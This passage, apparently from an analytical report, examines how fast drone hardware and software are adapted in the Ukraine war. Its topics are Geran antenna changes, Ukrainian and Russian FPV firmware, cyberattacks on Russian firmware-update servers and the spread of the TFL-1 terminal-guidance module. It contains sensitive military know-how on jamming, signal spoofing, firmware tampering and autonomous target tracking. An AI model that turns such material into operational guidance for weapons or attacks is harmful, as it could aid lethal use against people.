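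| Date of use | Antenna | Elements | Months since previous design |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Iranian Nasir | 4 | – |
| Mid-2023 | Russian Kometa-M4 | 4 | About 9 |
| By January 2025 | Chinese circular design | 8 | About 18 |
| By March 2025 | Chinese design with two rings | 16 | 2 |
| About June 2025 | Chinese square grid | 16 | 3 |
| End of 2025 | Russian Kometa-M16 | 16 | About 6 |

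CSIS describes Russia's cycle of adaptation as "measured in weeks rather than years". That fairly describes the first half of 2025, when new antennas appeared about 9 and 13 weeks apart, but not the 18 months before January 2025, although the wrecks may not show every change in that period. Other Russian weapons had an eight-element antenna by March 2024, and CSIS could not tell whether the Geran had it too. In CSIS's own record, the number of elements doubled twice and then stayed at 16, although CSIS describes the growth as exponential.

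These intervals are closer to the time between releases than to the time taken to fix a problem, because a wreck does not show when Russian engineers noticed the problem. A new antenna type in the wreckage was also not always an improvement on the last, because the two Geran factories used different suppliers. The Alabuga factory bought mainly Chinese antennas, while the Izhevsk factory relied on Russian ones.

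One sequence suggests roughly how long a full response can take. Ukraine's monthly interception rate for Gerans rose from 77% in February 2024 to 97% in May. An apparent Russian technical report from later that year blamed a flaw in the eight-element antenna, which seemed to consist of two four-element units side by side, and recommended arranging the elements in a circle. Gerans carried a circular antenna by January 2025, eight months after the peak. The new antenna's match with the recommendation suggests a connection, but the antenna was Chinese, and interception rates depend on much besides antennas, as they did with Iskander missiles.

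Adding more antenna elements did not end Russia's jamming problem. In early 2026 a Ukrainian Air Force official claimed that electronic warfare could neutralise nearly half the Gerans in some night attacks.

Communications equipment spread more slowly than one might expect from the antenna dates. In November 2023 Ukrainians found a Geran with a mobile-phone modem, two antennas and a power bank in a 3D-printed box taped to its tail fin. Analysts thought the equipment reported the drone's position, so that if the signal stopped, Russian planners could guess where the air defences were and route later drones around them. By early 2025 some series of Gerans had a standard version of the equipment, and by June almost all Gerans carried one, still taped to the outside. Use thus became near-universal about nineteen months after the first known modem, and perhaps five months after the standard version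 appeared.

Russia first used mesh radios, which let each drone relay signals for its neighbours, in summer 2025 and had fitted them to every Geran series by early 2026, roughly five to nine months later. The radios work well only when many drones carry them, so Russia had a reason to fit them quickly. Russia also tried a Starlink satellite terminal, which turned up on a Geran in September 2024, but did not make it a standard part.

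The strongest evidence that changes take weeks concerns production. On 15 October 2025, Ukraine shot down a Geran with a satellite receiver that workers had installed on 8 October. A finished part can therefore reach combat within a week, but that doesn't include the time needed to design the part and obtain enough copies.

Wrecks also show Russia's hardware changes, such as a new antenna, more clearly than its software changes, which may leave no outward sign. Russia could have updated the Geran's software many times between the antenna changes in the table.

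### When the remedy needs parts

If the 200 anti-aircraft guns in the invented example had needed new antennas instead of new code, a data link would not have helped. If a factory made ten antennas a week and technicians fitted them as they arrived, the 101st gun would get its antenna in the eleventh week of production, however quickly the engineers had diagnosed the fault.

Engineers will often try changing the software first, because it is quicker and may be enough for a while. But a commander who hears that the fix is ready may wrongly assume that the weapon will work again. JDAM's performance fell to a new low within about two months of the improved systems' arrival. If a jammer has become too strong for the existing antenna, a second patch may arrive as quickly as the first but achieve much less.

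Weapons that a force uses up quickly are easier to update. Russia could change its Geran fleet by fitting new parts on the production line and firing off the older drones, without needing to recall them. An army that keeps its launchers for decades has to bring each one to a workshop. Stored shells and bombs fall in between. They are expendable, but a large stockpile keeps the old design in service until the weapons are modified or used up.

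Adding hardware can also make later software changes easier. Once Gerans carried modems and cameras, operators could watch live video and redirect the drones in flight. Russia could then presumably change how the drones used that equipment by loading new code, without waiting another nineteen months for new hardware to spread.

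## Ukrainian drone software under jamming

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small aircraft, usually with four rotors, whose pilot steers it while wearing goggles that show the view from its camera. Both armies in Ukraine fit these drones with explosives and fly them into vehicles and soldiers. The pilot normally needs a radio link all the way to the target, so jamming that would only push a Geran off course can make an FPV drone crash. Ukrainian engineers have responded partly by rewriting the drone's software, without needing the manufacturer's help. Officers and commentators often say how quickly this contest moves, but hardly any of their figures measure how long a software change took.

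### Three parts that run software

The flight controller is a circuit board that reads the drone's motion sensors and adjusts its motors to keep it steady. The board's firmware also handles flight modes, the data shown over the pilot's video, a flight log and the failsafe, which is what the drone does when it loses its signal (Prokhorov, *FPV UAV Firmware Review & Deployment*, 2024). The control radio carries the pilot's commands to a receiver on the drone. The video link, usually a separate radio, sends the camera's video back.

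Most drones on both sides rely on open-source programs, whose code anyone may read and change. A Swedish master sergeant describes the two main ones, Betaflight and ExpressLRS, in the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences' *How software modifications affects drone warfare*. Betaflight runs the flight controller and ExpressLRS runs the control radio. Both come from civilian hobby drones, and their standard versions offer only frequencies that peacetime regulations allow.

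Open code lets drone units fix faults without going through a supplier, a step that delayed fixes to other weapons. When Excalibur shells began to miss, Ukrainian officials could only report the problem to the United States, but a unit that flies Betaflight drones and has a competent programmer can find the fault, change the code and load the result itself. An analyst with the callsign Alex, from the Ukrainian National Guard's Typhoon drone unit, said in an interview for *Of fiber-optics and FPVs* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) that many pilots and engineers use the same Chinese components. Code written for one unit's drones therefore has a fair chance of running on another's. Because the code is open, Russian programmers have also been able to make their own versions of both programs.

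### What MILELRS and MILBETA changed

MILELRS is a Ukrainian adaptation of ExpressLRS, and MILBETA is its companion for the flight controller, adapted from Betaflight. Schwennesen visited a strike unit's workshop in January 2026 and describes both in *Eyewitness to war*.

The most basic change is a wider choice of frequencies. An enemy can guess which bands a hobby drone will use and jam them. Crews using the military versions can switch to a frequency that the local jammer does not cover, if the radio's chip and antenna support it.

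The software can also switch channels automatically. According to the Swedish article, a standard drone shuts off its motors within seconds of losing commands. To switch manually, a pilot in goggles would have to notice the jamming, choose another frequency and change to it before then. MILELRS also works with several receivers on one drone, so the pilot may keep control through one when a jammer blocks another.

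Jamming diagnostics help the pilot understand whether a signal is fading because of distance, a hill or a jammer. The best response depends on the cause. Climbing, for instance, restores a signal blocked by a hill, but it may expose the drone to more jamming. The Swedish author adds that Ukrainian software can help a pilot work out a jammer's direction, and knew of no Russian version that could.

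A drone's failsafe, which controls what it does after losing its signal, matters more in war than in recreational flying. Betaflight's standard options are to stop the motors and drop, make a controlled descent or fly home by GPS. All of them protect bystanders, but a combat drone that drops after a few seconds of noise is lost. Flying back can also be a weakness. *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) describes a Ukrainian jamming unit that faced Russian drones programmed to return to where they last had a stable signal. The unit switched its jammer on and off, making the drones turn back and come forward again until they ran out of fuel. New code could remove this weakness. Schwennesen does not mention what MILBETA does after losing its signal, but at least one Russian group has lengthened the delay before the motors stop.

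Much of these programs' speed comes from work done in advance. Once the firmware includes automatic switching, a drone can get around some new jammers in mid-flight without an update, and a crew can get around others by changing a setting. Programmers have to write new code only when the jamming defeats every option the software already offers. A crew that recovers from jamming in a day may therefore be using months-old firmware.

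Schwennesen calls the Ukrainian control links remarkably resistant to jamming, but he gives no loss rates, and he was visiting the people who build the drones. A Russian technician quoted in TASS's *All Russian FPV drones run on domestic firmware* claimed in March 2026 that Ukrainian firmware was weaker than Russian firmware, also without giving figures. Schwennesen reports one weakness in the links, which is that they change frequency in a predictable pattern. Russia could in theory use this to fake the control signal, although its forces have been much better at jamming signals with noise.

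### From a lost flight to a new version

Alex's account comes closest to following one problem from start to finish. A pilot takes off and loses control after ten minutes. The analysts review the frequencies, the drone's altitude and its route, and collect such data over longer periods to find patterns. They also study reports of which frequencies the Russian jammers cover, then tell the pilots which control and video frequencies still work.

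This loop ends with a new setting, much like the radar adjustments on the destroyer Stockdale. Alex did not say how long it takes. The diagnosis is probably the slow part, because one lost flight is rarely enough to identify the cause. Russian units also lack the power and staff to run their jammers day and night, so two flights on the same frequency can end differently even when neither side has changed any software.

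If no usable frequency is left, engineers have to write new code. In the workshop Schwennesen visited, the combat unit's own engineers developed custom firmware and worked directly with private companies. They also assembled and tested the drones just before the explosives were attached, so they could presumably load a new version then, without a courier or a data link. *The drone war is becoming a race to adapt, rather than perfect* (Brull, 2026) describes a longer loop, in which operators report to manufacturers, who redesign the drone and send it back to the front. Brull runs a company that makes materials for drones, so he has a commercial interest in praising quick redesign.

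None of these accounts gives a date for any change, so the fix time, first-unit time and fleet time of MILELRS and MILBETA are unknown. Judging by the accounts, the times could be short because the person who notices a problem, the one who writes the code and the one who loads it may all work for the same unit.

Approval is probably quicker too. *The evolution of unmanned systems in Ukraine*, a Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences paper by the same Swedish author, recommends building and testing ideas that work well enough instead of going through a long process to perfect a product. An army can accept that more easily for an FPV drone than for Patriot, because a bad release may waste a few dozen cheap drones, while a fault in an air-defence battery can leave a city without cover.

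### The cycle times people quote

Quoted figures for the pace of the drone war range from two weeks to several months. Breaking Defense's *‘They’re also learning’* (2023) reports two of the best known, from an electronic-warfare conference. More recent figures appear in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months*, which covers a forum in Kyiv, and in Muchitsch's article (2026) in *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons*.

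| Figure | Who gave it | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| About 8 weeks | Air Commodore Blythe Crawford, Royal Air Force, 2023 | How soon a new version has to follow the last, for drones and jamming in general |
| 2 months | Captain Iaroslav Kalinin, Ukrainian reserve officer, 2023 | How soon a drone design becomes obsolete |
| 3 months in writing, 3 weeks in speech | Patt, Hudson Institute, 2024 | How long a Ukrainian radio lasts before it needs reprogramming |
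| 2 weeks to a month | The Swedish master sergeant, on 2024–25 | Time between releases of one Russian group's drone software |
| "Several months" | Maria Berlinska, head of the Victory Drones project, September 2026 | How soon technology at the front can change |
| "Months" | Muchitsch, December 2026 | How soon Ukraine wears down a new Russian advantage |

Only the figures for the Ukrainian radio and the Russian releases are specifically about software. The others mix software with hardware, tactics and the enemy's response. Lieutenant General Aguto's figure of "weeks or months" was also about the enemy's response.

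Crawford said that to keep up, a force releasing version 1.1 must release version 1.2 within eight weeks. He did not say that Ukraine achieved this. Even a force that does may have the right software for only part of the time. For example, if Russia defeats each version eight weeks after its first use, a drone that gets the new version at the end of the third week can use it effectively for only five weeks.

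Muchitsch bases his figure on interception rates. He reports that Ukraine intercepted 50–60% of Russia's jet-powered attack drones in the early summer of 2026 and 77.4% a few months later, by the Ukrainian General Staff's count. As with the Iskander, these rates can't show how much of the change was due to software.

Ukrainian officials and commanders also spoke in 2026 mostly about the enemy's pace and equipment. Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises the president on defence technology, said on 19 November that Russia had increased its use of cable-controlled Molniya attack drones in recent days, according to NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026). At the Kyiv forum, the drone brigade commander Yurii Fedorenko warned that many Ukrainian strike crews could lose their effectiveness unless Ukraine found a replacement for Starlink, the American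 satellite internet service. Neither man said how long Ukraine takes to change its own software.

Berlinska, who is not an official, wanted engineers to forecast Russian developments six months to a year ahead. Her proposal makes most sense for hardware, because a factory may have to order a new component before the threat appears, while a programmer can often wait to see what the enemy does.

### The shift to fibre-optic cable

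A jammer can defeat a drone even when its control link works, because the pilot also needs the video feed. Schwennesen found that video was more vulnerable than control on both sides. Analogue video uses a wide band and a fairly strong signal, which makes it easy to detect and overpower. One engineer told him that Russia was trying to block the pilot's view, not take over the drone.

MILELRS protects the control link, so it cannot solve this problem. Digital video holds up better but costs more and reaches the pilot later. Schwennesen says that a difference in delay such as that between 20 and 100 milliseconds can decide an attack. At 100 km/h, a drone travels about 0.6 metres in 20 milliseconds and 2.8 metres in 100, so with the longer delay the pilot steers by a view from more than two metres further back.

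A fibre-optic drone avoids both problems by unrolling a thin cable behind it, which carries the commands and the picture as light. By September 2026, such drones made up 70% of those used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). Alex's unit, which was searching for usable frequencies in late 2025, is part of the National Guard.

The Guard would have had much less reason to change most of its drones if new code had kept the radio links working well enough. But jamming was probably not the only reason for the change. According to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, fibre-optic drones are also harder to detect because they transmit nothing. A crew might prefer them even if its firmware could beat every jammer. The two percentages measure the size of the shift but not its speed, and they cover only one part of Ukraine's forces.

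Radio software is still useful because cables fail. In *Ukraine Unveils Dual-Control FPV Drone That Stays Online*, Khomenko reports that Ukrainian soldiers have tested a drone with both a cable and a radio, so that one can take over from the other. Terminal guidance is another way to deal with jamming.

Ukrainian jamming units also cannot stop Russian fibre-optic drones, however often they reprogram their equipment. According to the Lowy Institute, this led Ukraine to develop interceptor drones, and Russia adapted to those very quickly. Some of its measures needed no code, such as flying higher and painting drones to make them harder to see.

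### A radar with range to spare

Defenders who have to shoot a drone down need to detect it early. On 8 September 2025 the Dutch company Robin Radar (2025) announced a software upgrade for IRIS, a small drone-detection radar used in Ukraine. The upgrade adds a mode that raises the instrumented range, the distance out to which the radar processes echoes, from 5 to 12 km. Operators can switch between the two ranges in minutes. The company said every IRIS could get the upgrade in the field without new hardware.

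A Shahed flying at 180 km/h covers 5 km in 100 seconds and 12 km in 240. A mobile gun crew could therefore get up to 140 seconds more warning.

The radar may not detect every drone at 12 km. Radar echoes weaken with the fourth power of distance, so a drone's echo is about 33 times weaker at 12 km than at 5 km. Robin Radar made its claim about Shaheds and other fixed-wing drones, which are generally larger than FPV drones. Anderson (2025), in *After Ukrainian testing, drone detection radar doubles range with simple software patch*, a report for Ars Technica, wrote more broadly that the radar could now detect drones at more than twice the distance. The research organisation TNO (2026), which is developing an airborne radar with Robin Radar, still describes IRIS as covering the layer from 2 to 7 km, with 12 km as a special mode.

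Robin Radar built the mode from Ukrainian operators' feedback in what it called "record time", but gave no figure. The 51 radars that the Netherlands donated were due to reach Ukraine in stages in the last quarter of 2024, according to Janes' *Ukraine conflict Netherlands to donate C-UASs to Ukraine*. If the crews of those radars prompted the change, it took at most about eleven months from their first reports to the announcement. Some crews had the mode before the announcement, because the company tested it on radars in Ukraine. The company did not say how many of the radars there had received the upgrade.

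### What constant change costs

Software that anyone can change ends up in many versions. The Swedish author knew of at least 25 builds of drone software, not counting the Ukrainian ones. A transmitter and a receiver have to use compatible versions, so a crew that updates its controller may be unable to fly the drones it already has. If it has 30 drones in store and each takes ten minutes to update, the crew needs either five hours to update them all or a second controller that still runs the old version.

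Units also get new equipment at different times. In June 2026 the Rarog brigade received control kits meant to keep its drones flying under jamming, which donors paid for through the government's fundraising site, UNITED24 (2026). A unit that depends on donations may get such equipment well after a unit with its own engineers. The most detailed accounts come from Typhoon, a special forces unit, and from a workshop under what Schwennesen calls an elite directorate, and ordinary brigades are probably slower.

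Training adds to the problem. Alex said a new pilot needs at least three months to reach beginner level. If equipment changes every eight weeks, it will change at least once before a trainee reaches that level.

Large stockpiles lose value for the same reason. Tom's Hardware's *Swedish Army's AI drone swarm tech* reports that Sweden's army chief, Major General Jonny Lindfors, said storing 100,000 drones would make no sense because the technology becomes obsolete too quickly. New firmware can make a stored drone usable again if its software is the only outdated part, but not if the enemy jams every frequency its radio can use.

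Frequent small deliveries reduce this risk. On 30 June 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, announced that units would get a guaranteed minimum supply of drones every month (Костенко, 2026, *Міноборони запроваджує нову програму забезпечення військових дронами*). The measure concerns supply, but it could also keep software current if the factory loads the latest version, much as using up old Gerans lets Russia bring in new parts. But a drone that takes two months to get from the factory to the front will be obsolete on arrival, by Kalinin's estimate, unless the unit can update it.

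## Russian drone firmware and how it is distributed

Russian drone units also rely on software from outside the defence industry. *'DIY Warfare'* (Omelicheva, 2026) gives the example of Orbita, a communications and targeting system that no state contractor designed and that was used in a drone strike in Chasiv Yar in 2025. Outsiders recorded version numbers and dates for two other volunteer projects, so their timing is better documented than that of Ukraine's MILELRS and MILBETA. One adapts Betaflight and ExpressLRS, the open-source programs that most FPV drones run. The other, called "1001", alters the firmware of ready-made camera drones from the Chinese company DJI.

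### TLRS and TBF

The group behind the FPV software began by collecting donations for Russian units. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences, it started modifying ExpressLRS in 2024 and that August named the result TLRS, said to stand for "Totalitarian LRS". The software was then at version 5.2, and the tenth version came out almost a year later. The group also makes TBF, a matching adaptation of Betaflight.

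The group went from version 5.2 to version 10 in just under a year. That is five new whole-number versions, or about one every ten weeks, so its monthly or even fortnightly updates must include smaller ones. Neither interval measures how long the group took to respond to any particular Ukrainian method.

Much of the work dealt with one such method, in which Ukrainian operators imitated the pilot's control signal and crashed the drone by commanding it to stop its motors or turn upside down. The developers changed the pattern in which the radio hops between frequencies and claimed the new pattern was harder to fake. They also removed the option of stopping the motors in flight, so a false command to stop would have no effect.

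A genuine command to disarm then had no effect either, so operators could not turn off the motors once they had armed them, and this led to some injuries. Arming a drone in the workshop and trying to stop it would have exposed the problem in a few minutes. Either nobody did this or the developers accepted the risk. Skipping regression tests, which are meant to catch such side effects, is one way to keep to a fortnightly release schedule. Some argue that a bad release wastes only a few cheap drones, but that argument is weaker when a fault can injure the crew, who have to stand next to the propellers.

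TBF 7.7, released on 16 December 2025, shows a warning when the drone receives a command to stop its motors. If the pilot did not send the command, a Ukrainian unit capable of faking the signal is probably nearby. The warning was introduced sixteen months after TLRS got its name, but the developers may have started work on it only weeks before the release, so the sixteen months do not measure how long the fix took.

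### Twenty-five builds, four of them current

A Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences author knew of at least 25 builds, about four of which received regular updates during 2025. Crews using the others had increasingly outdated software, however often new versions of TBF came out. The group says it has stopped developing TLRS too, though units probably still share copies on Telegram, a messaging app. Users of those copies can expect no more fixes from the original developers.

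The newest version was not always the best choice. The developers seem to have received constant reports from the field, and knew which version still worked best in each area. If version 9 works against the jamming around one town and version 10 around another, a commander has no reason to put most drones on version 10. Fleet time is therefore less useful for such a force than for Patriot, where every battery needed the same correction.

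Larger TBF releases take longer than a fortnight. www1.ru's *Domestic software for FPV drones created by Russian military* (2026) reported on 4 April that the developers were still finalising the TBF firmware, with version 8 expected. That was almost sixteen weeks after version 7.7, although they may have issued smaller updates in between. The delay also held up a finished new configurator, the program crews use to change a drone's settings. It works with almost any drone and any version of the firmware, so a crew could use it to set up drones running different versions. The developers planned to share it on a specialised platform and in closed army groups.

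The Russian technician who called Ukrainian firmware weaker also told TASS that all Russian FPV drones run domestic firmware, and that the software for the receiver and the flight controller is "our own development". If he meant adaptations like TLRS and TBF, this is only partly true. One technician is also unlikely to know which firmware every unit uses.

There is less evidence of what new firmware achieves in combat than of its release. In September 2025 soldiers told www1.ru (2025) that new firmware let the Molniya-2, a fixed-wing attack drone, fly straight on autopilot through a jammed area until the pilot regained control. They claimed that more than 90% of the drones now hit their targets, but without a comparable rate from before the update, it is unclear how much the firmware helped. At its stated speed of 120 km/h, the drone covers 2 km in a minute, which may be enough to leave a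 small jammer's range, but the pilot cannot follow a moving target while the drone is on autopilot. By November 2026 Russia was using more Molniyas controlled by cable, so the autopilot had probably not solved the jamming problem everywhere.

### How "1001" reaches a drone

DJI's Mavic is a small folding quadcopter that both armies use, mainly for reconnaissance. Shakirov's *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network* reports that a volunteer group called Russian Hackers for the Front opened a Telegram channel in early July 2023 and released the first version of its "1001" firmware for the Mavic 3 a few weeks later. The firmware stops the drone from broadcasting its identity to DJI's detection equipment. It also removes DJI's limits on where, how high and how far the drone may fly, and lets it fly without GPS so that spoofing cannot mislead it. The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow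 to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* adds that it lets the drone use high-capacity batteries.

Most of these changes remove restrictions that DJI had put in the software. The aircraft could already fly higher and farther.

The group distributes the firmware through service centres rather than as a download. It gives the centres specially prepared laptops, called terminals, which receive new versions from its server. Staff use the laptops to install the firmware on drones that people bring in. In August 2024 the group claimed to have more than 400 centres, most of them in the war zone, according to the drone news site DroneXL. Shakirov thinks it chose this method to keep the firmware away from civilians and Ukrainians, although there are occasional reports of leaked copies.

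A new version therefore travels by data link to the laptop and then by cable to the drone. Every connected centre could have it within a day of release, whereas the corrected Patriot software of 1991 took ten days to reach Dhahran. A drone already at the front has to be brought back to a centre to get the new version.

By the time of a cyberattack in early July 2025, "1001" had reached version 53. If the group numbered its releases consecutively, it made 52 updates in about 101 weeks, or one every two weeks on average. This matches the fastest pace reported for TLRS.

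Some of these updates had little to do with the fighting. In August 2024 the group announced that it had adapted "1001" to the Mavic 3 Multispectral, which it admitted was not a common model. It had also added support for DJI's latest official firmware on several other models, which kept "1001" compatible with drones that came with newer DJI software. The fortnightly pace therefore partly reflects DJI's own products and releases, and is not a measure of how quickly the group responded to Ukrainian jamming.

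### What 500 drones a day means

The group and its service centres have announced several running totals, and Shakirov used them to calculate a daily rate. In January 2026, Samuel Bendett, an American analyst of Russian military technology, passed on a later total from Russian military bloggers.

| Date | Claimed total | Source of the claim | Average per day since previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
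| Late July 2023 | 0 | – | – |
| 16 August 2024 | 100,000 | The group | About 260 |
| 2 March 2025 | 200,000 | The group | About 505 |
| End of May 2025 | 250,000 | The service centres | About 560 |
| Late January 2026 | Over 400,000 | Russian bloggers | About 630 |

The last row is the least certain. *400,000 Modified DJI Mavics in Ukraine Redefine the Western Procurement Risk Calculus*, published by Robotics Press, reports the bloggers' number but does not mention "1001", so the count may include drones with other firmware. Robotics Press treats the number as an order-of-magnitude estimate. The rise from 560 to 630 a day may therefore result only from combining two different counts.

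Bendett had also questioned the group's total in August 2024, when it announced more than 90,000 modified drones, and argued that nobody could verify it. Shakirov replied that the figures were not far-fetched, because 500 drones a day across 400 centres is only one or two each. The centres could therefore have done the work, but they may not have had that many drones to modify. The group could probably count installations accurately through its terminals, but it had an interest in looking successful, and outsiders cannot inspect its records. It might also have counted drones twice when they came back for a newer version.

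Even if the totals are right, they probably reflect the supply of drones more than the capacity of the centres. DJI has stopped selling to Russia and Ukraine, so both get its drones through third parties, and a centre can convert only the drones it receives. If each centre could convert ten a day (an invented figure), the network could convert 4,000 a day, at least seven times the claimed rate. The real capacity is unknown, and busy centres near the front may have had queues while others were idle.

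Most of the "1001" conversions were probably of new drones, so the daily rate mainly reflects how many new drones were supplied with the firmware rather than how quickly drones already in use were updated. StrategyPage's *Warplanes* (2023) describes a different Russian modification for DJI quadcopters, which distributors could apply before shipping the drones to military customers, though owners could also add it to drones already in use.

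At 500 to 560 drones a day, each fortnightly version would have gone onto about 7,000 to 7,800 drones before the next one replaced it. The totals do not show how many older drones came back for an update, so they cannot be used to work out how long a version took to reach the whole fleet. Replacing lost drones would still have kept the fleet fairly up to date. If a Mavic lasts a month and its replacement comes straight from a centre, the new drone's firmware is about two versions newer, and the crew has not had to update anything.

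Captured drones are another source of supply, and Russian developers have tried to avoid having to reprogram them. *Ценный «Чернозем»* (Волков and Горбунов, 2026), an article in the newspaper Izvestia, describes a module that replaces a captured FPV drone's control unit in a few minutes, without reprogramming the drone. Changing the part may be quicker than changing the software, because the new part comes with its own software. The article says the module could allow faster reuse of captured drones, but this is not yet a measured result.

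### Attacks on the servers

In November 2026 the Russian drone designer Dmitry Kuzyakin said phone-style firmware updates had revolutionized drones, and he called this "war by subscription" (Алешин, 2026, *Эксперт Кузякин рассказал, как обновление прошивки поменяло беспилотники*). Subscribers depend on the supplier's servers, and attackers had already targeted two Russian projects that worked this way.

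The first attack, in February 2024, hit COS Project, a volunteer effort that makes firmware for drone controllers and monitors. Both Ukraine's military intelligence agency (GUR) and the hacker group IT Army of Ukraine claimed responsibility. Shakirov writes that users could not update their controllers through the project's servers, apparently because the attackers had flooded the servers with traffic.

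GUR claimed a much larger effect. It said that shutting down the servers made the software treat Russian users as foreign and deny them access, and that they probably could not fly drones by remote control as a result (Andreikovets, *GUR announced a cyber attack on the Russians*). Kyiv Post reported the same effects, but its source was also GUR, so its report is not independent confirmation.

A server failure can ground every drone if the software has to contact the server before each use, but crews that need the server only for updates can keep flying with the software they have. GUR said only that remote control was "probably" impossible, and added that the Russians were trying to get round this by switching to manual control. Shakirov's more modest account is easier to accept because it requires only that the update service stopped.

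Intruders attacked "1001" in early July 2025. They got into the group's servers, put a false message on terminals and then turned the servers off. The group told service centres to disable their terminals until further notice, which stopped installations at hundreds of centres at once. Nobody had claimed responsibility when Shakirov wrote about the attack, but he thought a Ukrainian intelligence agency was a reasonable guess.

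Each day of the pause would have left 500 to 560 drones without the firmware, or about 3,500 to 3,900 a week. Later that month The Record wrote that the attack had "briefly" disabled the systems, which suggests days or a few weeks, though some terminals may have stayed off for longer. Drones that already had "1001" could presumably keep flying, and Russian units had other firmware to choose from. Centres with spare capacity could also have caught up, clearing a week's backlog in another week if they worked at twice the usual pace. If the bloggers' count is comparable with the group's, the average rate between June 2025 and January 2026 was at least as high as in the spring, despite the pause.

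The attackers might have done more harm by leaving the servers on. If they could put a false message on the terminals, they might also have been able to send out altered firmware, which the centres would then have installed on hundreds of drones a day. The group first called this extremely unlikely, then checked the firmware installed in the week before the attack and reported no changes. At the spring rate, that firmware would have gone onto about 3,900 drones. No one outside the group has confirmed this finding, and the group had good reason to reassure its users.

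Altered firmware would have been hard to remove because, according to Shakirov, a drone with "1001" cannot go back to DJI's original software. The group would have had to prepare a clean version, get its terminals working again and persuade crews to bring their drones back from the front.

TLRS is less vulnerable to this kind of attack, because copies on Telegram and on soldiers' computers would survive the loss of any one server. But its developers could not have paused installations everywhere with a single order, as the "1001" group did. Even after it became clear that operators could not stop their motors, any crew with an old copy could keep installing it.

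## Adding target recognition and terminal guidance to drones

Terminal guidance lets a drone finish its attack even if a jammer near the target cuts the radio link. Ukraine began putting it on large numbers of FPV drones in 2025, and its spread is the closest available evidence of how fast a force can add autonomy to its weapons. The best-documented system is TFL-1, made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. It went from its first known use by a combat unit to mass production in six months. Ten months after that, it was probably still on fewer than half of new drones.

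### How a guidance module works

A guidance module is a small computer that takes the drone's camera picture and sends steering commands to the flight controller. The pilot flies the drone to the area by radio, finds a target in the video and marks it. Tracking software then stores the marked patch of the picture, looks for it in each new frame and steers towards it. One such module, TFL-1, takes control for the last 500 metres, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor, a newsletter on Ukrainian defence technology. At 80 km/h, the top speed of its maker's own drone, the module would steer for about 22 seconds.

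A tracker can follow a tank or a bush without identifying it. Recognition software uses a trained model to label parts of the picture as, for example, an armoured vehicle, and can do this before anyone has marked anything. TFL-1 offers both tracking and recognition. *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*, Velhan's summary of reporting by the French newspaper Le Monde, lists a manual tracking mode, an AI targeting mode and a neural-network mode for armoured targets.

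Tracking is difficult partly because the picture changes so much during the approach. As the drone closes from 500 metres to 50, the target becomes ten times wider on the screen, so the software has to keep updating its stored image of the target. If some of the background gets into that image, the drone may follow the background instead.

TFL-1 also has a cruise mode for when jamming starts earlier in the flight. The drone holds its course until the pilot regains control, much as the Russian Molniya-2 does on autopilot. Cruise mode does not choose or pursue a target.

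### TFL-1 from one brigade to tens of thousands a month

| Date | Step | Months since first known unit use |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Yaroslav Azhnyuk founds The Fourth Law | −16 |
| March 2025 | The 58th Motorized Infantry Brigade starts flying drones with TFL-1 | 0 |
| June 2025 | The company reports delivering its own TFL-1 drones to a marine battalion | 3 |
| July 2025 | The company announces TFL-1 publicly | 4 |
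| September 2025 | The drone maker Vyriy announces mass production of an FPV drone with TFL-1 as standard | 6 |
| November 2025 | About 20 brigades use TFL-1 | 8 |
| April 2026 | A second type of FPV drone with TFL-1 gets state approval | 13 |
| July 2026 | Ukrainian factories produce tens of thousands of drones a month with the company's modules | 16 |

The date of first use comes from the 58th Brigade. Although the company passed it on, this is better evidence than a maker's own claim. Litnarovych's *Ukrainian AI Drone Maker Reveals Game-Changing TFL-1 Autonomous Drone* quotes the brigade's commander, Colonel Ruslan Shevchuk, saying the system helped his troops overcome jamming. Azhnyuk himself reported the June delivery, according to dev.ua's *The founder of miltech startup TheFourthLaw said the company's autonomy module increases*. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian developer of AI systems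 for FPV drones attracts funding* (2025) reported that more than a dozen manufacturers had TFL-1 in their drones by the time of the public announcement.

The Fourth Law took at most 16 months to go from its founding to a working system in a combat unit. That is much longer than the two weeks to three months the US Navy needed for Aegis fixes, but the company was developing a new product. Litnarovych's *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones* gives the development time as nearly two years, which fits if the company counted up to mass production in September 2025.

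Units at first bought the module in small numbers. Velhan describes one that tried ten, hit the target every time and ordered 30 more. The 412th Nemesis Brigade bought 100. Each commander could try the module on a few drones before relying on it, so these purchases worked somewhat like canary releases. They also slowed the module's spread, because a unit that had not run its own trial had little reason to place a large order.

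The module spread further because other companies could fit it to drones they already made. Tech.eu's *The Fourth Law secures investment to advance drone AI for Ukraine* (2026) reports that the module works with different airframes, ground stations and communication links. According to DroneXL (2026), The Fourth Law and TAF Industries, a large drone maker, started work on a joint drone, the Kolibri 10 Advance, in the spring of 2026, and Ukrainian units could order it by 21 July, less than five months later.

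State approval added time. Ukraine has to enter a drone in its official catalogue, a step called codification, before units can buy it through the main state channels. In razomua.media's *FPV at the price of a smartphone*, Azhnyuk said this took significantly longer for his company's autonomous drone than for ordinary FPVs because the rules were stricter. By April 2026, only two types of FPV drone with TFL-1 had been codified, according to the company's count in *Ukrainian Armor and The Fourth Law collaborate on a new EW-resistant drone* (Smith, 2026). Units could avoid waiting for a codified drone by buying the module separately for about $50 and adding it to drones they already had.

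Nobody has published a total for the modules delivered. In July 2025 the company said it could make hundreds of thousands of modules and drones a month. A year later, according to DroneXL, factories were making tens of thousands of drones a month with the company's modules. Unless the company was selling most of its modules separately, it had capacity to spare, and the spread was probably slowed by orders, approval and the work of fitting modules to each type of drone.

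### New parts and new code

A drone without a guidance module has no computer able to process the video, so someone has to install the module before the drone can get terminal guidance. After that, the maker can improve tracking or recognition with software updates alone, as long as the camera and processor are good enough.

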